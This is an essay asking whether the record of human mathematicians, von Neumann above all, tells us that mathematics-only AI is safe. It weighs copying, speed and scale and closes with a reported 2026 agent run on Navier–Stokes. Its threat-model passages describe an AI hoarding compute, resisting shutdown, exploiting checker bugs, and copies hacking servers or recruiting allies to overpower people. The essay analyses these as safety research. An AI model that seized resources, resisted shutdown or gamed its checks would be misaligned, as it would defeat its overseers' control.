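# Copying, Speed and Scale: Does the Record of Human Mathematicians Tell Us Whether Mathematics-Only AI Is Safe?

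## The argument from human mathematicians and the reply from copying, speed and scale

A mathematics-only AI is an AI system trained and used only on mathematics, with no data about people, its own hardware or the wider world. The idea interests researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because a system that has learned nothing about people should have difficulty deceiving or manipulating them. It might still prove theorems that no person can.

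Great mathematicians have rarely had much worldly power, meaning the ability to change what happens outside mathematics, including against other people's wishes. Some people infer that an AI confined to mathematics would be harmless too. But a human mathematician has one body and a short working day, and needs employers and colleagues, while software can run around the clock in many copies. If mathematicians have had little power because of these limits, their history is poor evidence about an AI that doesn't share them.

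### Why leave people out of the training data

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, set out the main reasons for keeping knowledge of people out of an AI system. By a human model they mean anything in the system that represents human preferences, approval or behaviour. Their main worry is that human models make inspection less reliable. For example, a very capable system might design the public transport for a new city, and engineers might study the design before construction. If the system has no human model, a design that looks good to the engineers probably is good, because the system had no way to aim at their approval. A system that models the engineers could have aimed at their approval directly, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past exam papers,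 which raises the score but makes it a weaker measure of what the student knows.

They also worry about ordinary programming errors. The same mistake should do less damage in a system that pursues something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than in one full of information about what people like and hate. Their toy example is a flipped sign, which makes the system minimise what it should maximise. In a theorem prover, this would produce bad proofs. OpenAI had such an error in 2019, when a bug reversed the reward in an experiment that trained a language model on human ratings. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, because the raters had been told to give such text very low marks.

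Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a concrete plan of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what a neural network is computing, to check that the model considers nothing outside this sandbox of problems. Hubinger is fairly pessimistic about the plan because he thinks that, in the limit of training, the best STEM AIs would probably have goals that set them against humans. He thinks the plan works only if the sandbox and the tools stop a model from reaching that point. The sandbox is also incomplete, because a model that considers only what is inside it could still build other models that consider what is outside.

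He also argues that even if the plan succeeds and a STEM AI delivers nanotechnology, it could not help anyone make later AI systems safe, because its own safety depends on never thinking about humans. It could therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without helping to make it safe.

Mathematics is the easiest STEM subject to separate from information about the world, because a proof needs no experiments. How complete the separation is depends on the training data. A strict mathematics-only AI gets no human data. Its builders supply axioms and rules of inference and let it set its own problems, much as DeepMind's program MuZero learned chess and Go without studying human games. A loose version learns from textbooks and research papers, which contain more than mathematics. Textbooks have exercises about trains and interest rates, papers thank funding agencies, and even a library of computer-checked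 proofs includes its contributors' names and English comments unless someone removes them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that abstract puzzles also hold some information about their designers. The strict system's builders therefore reveal a little about their interests if they choose which theorems it should attempt.

Neither version describes the leading AI mathematicians of 2026. Those are general-purpose models that learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can also write software and hold conversations. Their results are good evidence of what copying does to mathematical work, but poor evidence of how a system with no information about people or computers would behave. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, asks how anyone can dismiss the possibility that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task if it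 can solve problems that generations of mathematicians could not. That is a fair question about existing models, but it would have much less force against a program that could only prove theorems, and it remains open whether such a program could reach the same level. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves allowed that modelling humans might be the best way to do some tasks well.

### The argument and the four limits

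Spelled out, the argument from human mathematicians runs like this:

1. Over several centuries, many people have had mathematical ability of the highest order.
2. Hardly any of them gained much worldly power, and those who did seldom owed it to their theorems.
3. So mathematical ability, even of the highest order, does not bring worldly power.
4. A mathematics-only AI would have mathematical ability and nothing else.
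5. So a mathematics-only AI would gain no worldly power, and would be harmless.

Premise 2 is roughly right. Pierre-Simon Laplace did become Napoleon's interior minister in 1799, but he lasted six weeks, and Napoleon later complained that he had carried the spirit of the infinitely small into government. Step 5 is slightly too strong, because a system with no power of its own can still do harm through the people who use its results. A mathematical result has an effect outside mathematics only when people, machines or accounts act on it, and whoever controls them may have plenty of power even if the mathematician has none.

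The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest. Premise 2 is about people and step 3 is about ability in general, so the inference works only if nothing about being a person held the mathematicians back. According to the reply, four things may have held them back.

One limit is single embodiment, meaning that a person is in one place, does one thing at a time and dies. Évariste Galois died after a duel in 1832, aged twenty, and his main work was published fourteen years later. A second limit is working hours. Henri Poincaré, among the most productive mathematicians of his age, worked only about four hours a day. A third is institutional dependence, the reliance on employers, journals, laboratories, armies or firms to check, fund or use one's work. Srinivasa Ramanujan was a clerk in Madras until G. H. Hardy, at Cambridge, took his 1913 letter seriously. A fourth, more personal limit is social dependence,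 the reliance on the cooperation and good opinion of other people, who can refuse. For years, members of the Göttingen faculty refused to let Emmy Noether teach under her own name because she was a woman.

### What copying, speed and scale change

A copy, or instance, is one running process of a trained model. Many copies can run at once from the same weights, the numbers set during training. A copy that works on a task over many steps, using tools and exchanging messages, is an agent. Serial speed is how fast one copy completes steps that it must do in order. Scale is the total amount of reasoning done by all copies over all the hours they run.

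Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists advantages that software minds might have over human ones, and several correspond closely to the four limits. A new human worker takes two or three decades to raise and train, and the first eighteen years alone cost $216,000 to $252,000 in the United States. Copying a digital mind requires only access to hardware that can run it. Fatigue need not matter either, since an operator could save a digital mind while it is fresh and restore that version whenever the running one tires. If skills come in separable modules, one copy could learn a technique and pass it to all the others. Copies that share a goal might also cooperate without the free-riding that weakens large human groups.

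Sotala calculates that a mind running only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thought every year. Extra copies help less with a task whose steps depend on one another. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from n processors as 1/((1 − f) + f/n), where f is the fraction of the work they can do in parallel. If 95% of a proof can be split up and 5% has to be done in sequence, a thousand copies finish about 19.6 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies still finish less than 20 times as fast. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, in which the parallel part grows and the sequential part stays the same. A million copies may therefore be more useful for attempting a much larger proof than for finishing a given proof sooner.

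The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* (2014) summarises his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. In a passage that the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence* reproduce, Bostrom calculates that a mind running a million times faster than a brain would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinker or group across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take.

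Copying leads to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, and serial speed leads to speed superintelligence. Neither directly produces his third form, quality superintelligence. For example, a thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician would all still be mediocre. Bostrom thought each form could eventually be used to produce the others, so the difference may not last.

There is also some doubt about how much adding researchers speeds up discovery, even when the researchers are human. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* compared lists of important discoveries with the number of working scientists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He argued that a field can only read and absorb so much, however many people are writing. Others answered that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One participant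 conceded that both explanations fit the facts and that nobody had evidence to decide between them. The difference matters for AI because copies could read one another's work far faster than people can, which would ease the limit on reading but would not make the remaining problems any easier.

Sotala notes that copying helps only if enough hardware exists, and that most of the other advantages on his list depend on minds being easy to modify, which they may not be. He also considers the objection that corporations and governments are already agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would only give the world more of the same. He replies that an organisation can add people but cannot make any of them think faster, and that organisations lose efficiency as they grow.

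### Lean and the checking of proofs

One part of mathematicians' dependence on institutions, the checking of proofs, has a well-developed replacement. Mathematicians usually accept a proof because other mathematicians have read it, which is slow and makes every author depend on other people's time. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do the checking. The author writes a statement, such as a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b, and then writes the proof as a kind of program. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from definitions and theorems it has already accepted. An author can leave a gap to fill later by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags every theorem that depends on the gap.

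Formalization means rewriting an ordinary proof in a language like this. People find it laborious because ordinary proofs skip many steps that a trained reader fills in without noticing.

Before computers could do much of this work, Alex Kontorovich (2023), in *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, imagined an AI that answers a great open question with a "million-line, dense, incomprehensible proof". If the proof were written in Lean, nobody would need to read it to know that the theorem holds, but somebody would still need to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on. Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what the mathematician meant or whether the theorem was worth proving.

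### Three questions for every case

The four limits are only candidates. To find out whether the human record carries over to AI in a given case, one has to ask of each limit:

1. Did this limit cause the human outcome?
2. Does it bind the AI?
3. What replaces it?

Copying, speed and scale matter only if their absence explains why human mathematicians have had little effect on the world. People who worry about AI tend to skip that question, which is a mistake. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, turned down the Fields Medal in 2006 and a million-dollar prize in 2010. If he had little worldly power because he had no use for it, ten thousand copies of him would have had no use for it either. Similarly, if a theorem about infinite sets has no way to affect anything outside mathematics, proving it a thousand times faster does not create one.

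The second question matters because software does not escape all four limits equally. Copying removes the limit of having a single body almost by definition. But the copies run on machines that somebody owns and pays for, and the owner can switch them off. Dependence on institutions could therefore constrain an AI more than it constrained Ramanujan, who was free to write to other mathematicians.

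Even when a limit caused the human outcome and does not apply to the AI, another usually replaces it, and the new limit can be looser or tighter. For example, a budget for computing time replaces the working day. Lean replaces the referee for checking correctness, but research still needs funding, and a bank still has to be persuaded to install an algorithm. The reply to the argument from human mathematicians therefore succeeds in a particular case only if the limit caused the human outcome, the AI escapes it, and any replacement restricts the AI less than the old limit would have.

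### Would more copies produce anything except more mathematics?

Those who think a mathematical goal could be dangerous have a famous example involving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who is said to have imagined an AI that turns the entire solar system into a computer to settle the conjecture. Bostrom uses the example in *Superintelligence*. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 12* (2014) lists it under what Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion, in which an AI diverts most resources into equipment for its task, at humanity's expense.

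The reasoning does not require the machine to be malicious or ambitious. More computing power raises the chance of finding a proof, so a system that selects whatever actions make a proof most likely will select actions that acquire computing power. Being switched off lowers the chance, so it will select actions that prevent that too. Finishing the job may not end the process. Bostrom's illustration is an agent that has to make exactly ten paperclips: once it has apparently made them, it can always gain a little by checking again that there really are ten. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains proofs that, under fairly broad conditions, most objectives are best served by gaining power and resources. On this view the innocence of the goal is no protection, and copying makes matters worse, because each extra copy is one more useful thing for the system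 to acquire. (When AI did help to prove the hypothesis, in November 2026, nothing of the kind happened, but the example concerns a far more capable system with a single fixed goal.)

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection among primates. He is right about the urge to dominate, but his objection does not answer the main argument, in which the AI seeks resources only as a means to a proof.

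A better objection is that the Riemann example implicitly assumes the AI has a lot of non-mathematical knowledge. To turn planets into computers, a system has to represent that planets and computers exist and that it runs on a computer. Participants in online discussions of AI safety have pressed this point by asking whether anyone expects a system to derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the handful of rules that define the natural numbers. They also argue that a program trained only to win at chess gains nothing from considering the world beyond the board, and that doing so uses capacity it could have used for chess, so training should remove such thoughts. Formal proof search resembles chess in this respect, so ten thousand copies of a strict mathematics-only AI would just produce a very large number of theorems.

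Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason for calm, which would apply to loose systems and even to general-purpose ones. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" splits intelligence into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), and they think that talk of superintelligence confuses the two. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) restates their thesis that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from any effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. On this account, many copies of a great mathematician would have capability without power, just as great mathematicians themselves did.

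Narayanan and Kapoor's position is strongest where the external limits are people who have to make a decision, and weaker where the effect comes from volume itself. An article published by O'Reilly gives hiring as an example of the weaker case. Employers who discriminated used to reject applicants one at a time, with a person responsible for each decision, but software can now reject them in bulk. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external, but "should be" is advice that owners of AI systems are free to ignore.

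The two camps disagree less about the strict system than they seem to. Some of those who expect a science-capable AI to be dangerous accept that formal theorem proving is an exception, because a designer can define success there without mentioning the future of the real world. The training reward can depend entirely on whether Lean accepts a proof, with no human judge. But they doubt that the exception extends very far. If people start rating proofs for interest or usefulness, the reward depends on human judgement, and a system that predicts the judges will score better than one that does not. Engineers have also never learned to secure computers against human intruders, let alone against a superhuman program already running on them. Even the strict system has a weakness. If Lean has a bug, training rewards exploiting it, and a system that learned to do so would have learned something about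 the software around it.

The argument from human mathematicians looks strongest for a strict system judged only by Lean, but that system is also the least obviously useful. Kumar and Garrabrant asked how anyone would turn a solved task such as theorem proving into a better future, and every answer involves people using the theorems.

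## John von Neumann and what copies of one expert would change

John von Neumann (1903–1957) is the strongest counterexample to the claim that great mathematicians have little power outside mathematics. He made his name in set theory and the mathematics of quantum physics before he was thirty, and in 1933 he joined the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton as its youngest professor. By his death he had helped design the atomic bomb and the modern computer, led the study that pushed the US Air Force into building intercontinental missiles, and served on the commission in charge of American nuclear energy. *Passing of a great mind* (Blair, 1957), an obituary in *Life* magazine, observed that the public hardly noticed his death, although his work had greatly strengthened the West in the nuclear arms race.

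Von Neumann's influence came through a series of posts, which makes his case unusually easy to analyze. For each post, we can ask who appointed him, what he knew besides mathematics, and whether a second von Neumann would have made any difference.

### The posts and the people who offered them

Von Neumann began military work in 1937, the year he became a US citizen, as a consultant to the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland. Oswald Veblen, a senior colleague at Princeton who had worked on artillery in Maryland during the First World War, brought him in. Von Neumann studied shock waves, the sudden jumps in pressure that explosions send out. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by a mathematician who had been his friend for 25 years, credits him with the first systematic theory of how shock waves reflect. The theory had a military use because a blast wave that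 bounces off the ground can merge with the wave still arriving, so a bomb does more damage if it explodes at the right height than on the ground. According to the Nuclear Museum's *John von Neumann*, he later oversaw the calculation of that height for the atomic bombs, along with estimates of the death tolls.

In late 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, asked von Neumann to visit as a consultant. The laboratory needed to bring together enough uranium or plutonium to explode, fast enough that the material did not blow itself apart first. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer was already experimenting with implosion, which uses ordinary explosives to drive the material inward from all sides. Von Neumann worked out the theory with Edward Teller and found that a spherical implosion would produce pressures high enough to compress the metal. He and James Tuck also suggested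 explosive lenses, shaped charges that bend the blast into an inward-moving sphere. Blair's obituary calls von Neumann the principal discoverer of implosion. Ulam, who was at Los Alamos, credits more people, and his account is more believable.

This took more than mathematics. Von Neumann had a degree in chemical engineering and knew most of the leading physicists from his work on quantum theory. He could also turn a physicist's description into mathematics almost at once, work on the problem, and then put it back into the physicist's terms, an ability Ulam thought perhaps somewhat rare among mathematicians.

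In April 1945 von Neumann joined the committee that selected target cities in Japan. The committee put Kyoto at the top of its list, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, removed it.

Von Neumann came to computers partly by luck. In the summer of 1944, on a railway platform near the Army laboratory, he met Herman Goldstine, an officer working on an electronic computer called ENIAC. Engineers had to rewire ENIAC for each new kind of problem. Over the next year, von Neumann worked out how a machine with fixed wiring could solve many kinds of problems by following coded instructions, although ENIAC's designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, claimed much of the credit for the idea. Ulam comments that logicians might have found the principle obvious, but that carrying it out with 1940s electronics was hard.

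RAND, a research organisation in California funded by the Air Force, wanted him as well. John Williams, who ran its mathematics division, offered him $200 a month for whatever ideas came to him while he was shaving. RAND's analysts applied game theory to nuclear strategy, and von Neumann had largely created game theory. His central theorem concerns two players with directly opposed interests. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose among their options. Then

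max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

In words, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the second player can limit them. Pure mathematics is enough to prove this, but not to decide which numbers belong in A when the players are the United States and the Soviet Union.

His most important post may have been on the missile committee of 1953–54. Trevor Gardner, a civilian Air Force official, set it up and asked von Neumann to chair it. The Air Force had doubted that a rocket could carry a heavy atomic warhead across the world and land it close to its target. The committee reported in February 1954 that hydrogen bombs would soon be light enough for a rocket to carry and powerful enough that a miss of two or three miles would not matter. Von Neumann knew how light the new bombs would be because he had worked on them.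 The committee recommended an urgent programme, and the Air Force gave its Atlas missile top priority a few months later.

President Eisenhower named von Neumann to the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1954 at the suggestion of its chairman, Lewis Strauss, an old friend of von Neumann's. The Senate confirmed him the following March. Strauss recalled that von Neumann could break the hardest problem into parts until everything looked simple. This was the only one of these posts to give him a formal share in governing, and he held one of the commission's five votes.

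### Where having one body mattered

Ulam writes that after the war von Neumann was "torn between conflicting demands on his time almost every moment". To join the commission, he had to take leave from Princeton and give up all his other commitments except chairing the missile committee. In the summer of 1955, a few months after his confirmation, X-rays showed the first signs of the cancer that killed him at 53.

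The biggest loss was probably to research. Von Neumann had started a general theory of automata meant to cover both computers and living organisms, but completed only the beginning. In one of his last articles he regretted that no single brain could have more than a passing knowledge of a third of pure mathematics. As a young man he believed that mathematical powers decline after about 26, though he raised the age as he got older.

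Von Neumann could not be copied. The nearest substitute was to recommend a friend, and in 1943 he got Ulam invited to Los Alamos because, according to the Linda Hall Library, one von Neumann "was not enough". The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's indicated a species superior to man. So when von Neumann died, nobody of equal ability was available to take over.

But his death damaged the research much more than the posts. Atlas made its first successful flight in December 1957, ten months after he died, because the Air Force had a programme, contractors and a budget that did not depend on him. The Institute for Advanced Study, by contrast, shut down his computer in 1958. It is much easier to replace a committee's chairman with somebody less brilliant than to hand over an unfinished theory in one person's head.

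### Where something else stopped him

Around 1950 von Neumann favoured preventive war, meaning a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had enough bombs to retaliate. It did not become policy. President Truman publicly rejected the idea in September 1950, and the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for advocating it in a newspaper interview.

More hours in the day would not have helped von Neumann here, because the decision belonged to the president, who had heard the argument and disagreed with it. A thousand copies of von Neumann would have repeated the same argument and made the same mistake. Ulam writes that his friend thought a calamity soon after 1945 was extremely likely, and suspects that he took too rational a view of history, perhaps because of "an over-formalized game theory approach".

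In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance. This ended his role in advising the government on nuclear weapons, though he was as good a physicist as before. Von Neumann, by contrast, kept his clearance and gained a seat on the commission. At this level, ability seems to have been necessary for influence but far from sufficient.

### Train once, run many

AI developers can copy their best expert, which Los Alamos could not do. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so anyone who has enough computing power to train one can also run a great many copies.

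In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version of the arithmetic in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI that could do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running one copy about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky put at 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

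That figure depends heavily on how long training lasts. Today's language models process text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as writing one afterwards, because the model also has to be corrected. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a common amount for large open models in 2024 and 2025, could write about 45 trillion tokens with the same computation, whatever its size. At 35 tokens a second, that is enough to run about 40,000 copies for a year, and fewer in practice, since reading also takes computation and chips run less efficiently when a model is writing than when it is training. Karnofsky's answer is thousands of times larger because his assumptions amount to a training run thousands of times longer. Even the low figure is far larger than the number of mathematicians any laboratory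 has ever had.

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave such a population its best-known name, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he expects the resources used to train a model to be able to run millions of copies of it, which is consistent with the size of chip clusters projected for about 2027. Each copy would work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or with others. Amodei adds that slow responses from the physical world or from other software might limit the copies.

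Recent estimates start from the supply of chips instead. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, projected how many AI chips the world's memory factories could support through 2027 and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, this gives 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the best current models. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes 40, so agents that never stopped would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million employees. The estimate covers AI chips worldwide, and the comparison with employees counts only hours, not the quality of the work.

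In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, a November 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Li found that the capacity to run agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' total computing power had risen only 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Copies of an AI mathematician would still have to compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. It also found that the world's newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second when each request was short, but only 500 million when the model had to work with a very long document. At 35 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 570 million copies handling short requests, or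 14 million working with long documents, which demanding research tends to need.

### A thousand von Neumanns at Los Alamos

Suppose Oppenheimer could have run a thousand copies of von Neumann, each knowing everything the original knew. Much of the scientific work would have suited them. Ulam lists separate problems that all had to be solved for the bomb, including how the neutrons multiplied, how the energy built up, how the material moved and how the radiation spread. Each needed different mathematics, so each could have had its own team of copies. (The Navier–Stokes case covers how far a single hard problem can be divided.) The copies could also have taken over much of the calculation that was too slow to do by hand, which is what drove von Neumann to computers.

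A large amount of calculation is not worth much by itself, however. Von Neumann once guessed that a planned study of the hydrogen bomb would take more steps of arithmetic than all of humanity had ever performed. He and Ulam then noticed that the world's schoolchildren do more multiplications than that every few years, but the children's arithmetic was not organised to solve any one problem.

Copies of von Neumann would also have had to wait for physical work. The plutonium came from reactors in Washington State, which produced enough for a bomb only in 1945, and more theory would not have made them run much faster. The engineers in Princeton took longer than planned to finish von Neumann's computer, and additional theorists could not have done the soldering for them.

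After the war the copies would have been even more useful. RAND, which had only a little of von Neumann's time, could also have had a copy working full time. Other copies could have continued his work on weather prediction and automata for decades, since losing one would hardly matter when the rest knew the same things. In these roles he was limited by having only one body, and copying would have removed that limit.

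The missile committee and the commission are different because a thousand copies could have drafted the reports, checked the estimates and prepared for every meeting, but the committee would still have had one chairman and each commissioner one vote. The work would have had to wait for the people entitled to decide. Something similar has already happened with software. In June 2026 The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the constraint as the company's AI produced more code, much as Amdahl's law predicts.

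The effect on security clearance is harder to assess. Vetting a thousand people takes a thousand investigations, whereas officials might think it enough to vet a thousand identical copies once. That would be quick, but a mistake would apply to every copy instead of one person. The American bomb project accepted Britain's clearance of the physicist Klaus Fuchs without vetting him itself. Fuchs worked on the hydrogen bomb with von Neumann and Teller while passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

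Copies could also get around the limit on seats by advising the people who hold them. In February 1954 a RAND analyst, Bruno Augenstein, reached much the same conclusions about missiles as von Neumann's committee, within days of its report. Officials could reasonably find some reassurance in the agreement, although von Neumann had been a RAND consultant for years. If copies of one expert had written both studies, the agreement would have meant very little, because copies can share the same faults, but a busy official might not have known or remembered that. Copies could also brief every commissioner, every general and the president's staff on the same morning, which would give them a kind of influence that no human adviser has had, even without a vote. Von Neumann's case is therefore less reassuring about general-purpose AI systems than his single seat suggests.

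### The same copies with nothing but mathematics

All of this assumes that each copy has von Neumann's other knowledge and skills as well as his mathematics. He delighted in gossip, and it seemed to Ulam that he was collecting human peculiarities. He knew ancient history in great detail and spoke several languages. Many people thought he was an excellent chairman, because he pressed his technical views hard but gave way easily on personal and organisational matters. Like him, the general-purpose models of 2026 have wide knowledge of people and the physical world, which a mathematics-only AI lacks.

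Von Neumann could not have held most of his posts if he had known only mathematics. A thousand copies of him with only that knowledge could not chair a committee or sit on a commission, and would not know that such bodies existed. At RAND they could prove the minimax theorem for every table of payoffs, but they could not work out what the payoffs were in any real situation. They could show that a machine with fixed wiring can in principle carry out any computation, which Alan Turing had essentially done by 1936, but they could not choose the valves needed to build one.

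The physics of explosions is the hard case because so much of the work was mathematical. Ulam had the impression that von Neumann treated the properties of physical objects as logical consequences of a few assumptions, without picturing the objects at all, and that he played "a deductive game" with these properties astonishingly well. If Ulam was right, copies of von Neumann that knew only mathematics could have done much of the work once somebody had written down the assumptions.

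Von Neumann was less confident about deduction. For the problems he cared about, nobody had proved the usual theorems guaranteeing that the equations of fluid motion have exactly one solution, and he thought the obvious forms of those theorems were probably false. He wrote that to tell which mathematical solution really occurs in nature, "we have to be guided almost entirely by physical intuition". A better mathematician could have reduced that dependence by proving more, but could not have removed it, because facts such as the properties of plutonium under pressure have to come from experiments.

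If a physicist gives the copies the equations for an imploding sphere of plutonium and its measured density, the copies are no longer working only on mathematics. A strict mathematics-only AI would have had no direct part in the bomb, though its users could have applied its general theorems about shock waves themselves. To get more useful help, users would have to give it some information about the world, and the most useful problems would require the most information.

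The same gap appears in Karnofsky's argument. He considers the objection that people could switch the servers off, and answers that the copies could recruit human allies, make money by trading, or find security holes in the company's computers. Each of these requires knowledge of people, markets or computers. Karnofsky stipulated an AI with the abilities of a human remote worker and assumed, for the sake of argument, that the copies would want to defeat humanity. Three hundred million copies of a theorem prover that did not know servers exist could not make any of these plans.

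The copies could still change who has power among humans. Los Alamos would have needed somebody to turn the physicists' questions into mathematics, send them to the copies, and judge which answers described a real explosion. Von Neumann was the obvious person for that job, and with a thousand tireless calculators working for him, he would have had more influence than he did.

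## The Navier–Stokes problem: thousands of agents for 88 hours

In September 2026 OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents, running an unreleased general-purpose model, to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had been working on it for about ninety years, and the agents answered it in 88 hours. The run was close to the thousand copies of von Neumann, but larger. It is a good test of how much the length of the working day holds human mathematicians back, which turns out to be less than one might expect.

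### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a moving fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. Viscosity evens out differences in speed, while the fluid's own motion, represented by the term (u·∇)u, can sharpen them. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of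 a million dollars.

OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that a smooth flow can break down. For every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time. The kinetic energy stays bounded throughout.

The flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals in towards an axis and flows out along it, so the core gets thinner and spins faster. If τ is the time left before the breakdown, the core's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2) and its height like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Its volume therefore shrinks like τ^(3/2−h), while the highest speeds grow without bound, like τ^(−1/2−h). The core's kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2−3h), which tends to zero because the volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows.

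The hard part is keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that blows up and call whatever is left over in the equation an outside force, but that force will usually blow up too. In OpenAI's proof, small oscillating pulses surround the core of the flow. These pulses draw energy from the surrounding flow and transport momentum in a way that cancels the part of the leftover force that would otherwise become infinite.

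Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the theorem therefore has no immediate practical consequences. The theorem's main effect outside mathematics was probably on OpenAI's reputation.

### How OpenAI ran the agents

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on Tuesday, September 1, the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new model since August 28, and it was already doing unusually well on mathematics, so they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that smooth flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.

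The staff also gave the agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found that such a fluid can blow up with no outside force. This made Navier–Stokes look like the best prospect, so the staff moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. The staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

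One group had a proof on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes, out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens on all the problems.

It is harder to say how many agents worked on Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI has not published an hour-by-hour count. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, but probably not for all 88 hours, because OpenAI moved many agents to the problem only after the Euler solution. Other groups were trying the same problem, so the total may have been higher at times.

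The simplest assumption is that 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours and wrote all 130 billion tokens. Each agent then wrote 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, and together they worked 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. If the Euler work instead took up the first 50 hours and the 10,000 agents ran only for the remaining 38, the total is 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years, plus whatever smaller groups did earlier. The token count is more certain than the agent-hours, and a single copy writing 41 tokens a second would have needed a hundred years to write that many.

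The agents mostly worked alone. On the simple assumption, each sent about 270 messages, or three an hour, and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent.

### Why an agent-hour is not a mathematician's hour

At 41 tokens a second, an agent writes about 1,800 words a minute, far faster than anyone can write or read. A mathematician might get through less text in a month than an agent does in an hour. This makes an agent-hour look like a larger unit of work than an hour of a mathematician's time.

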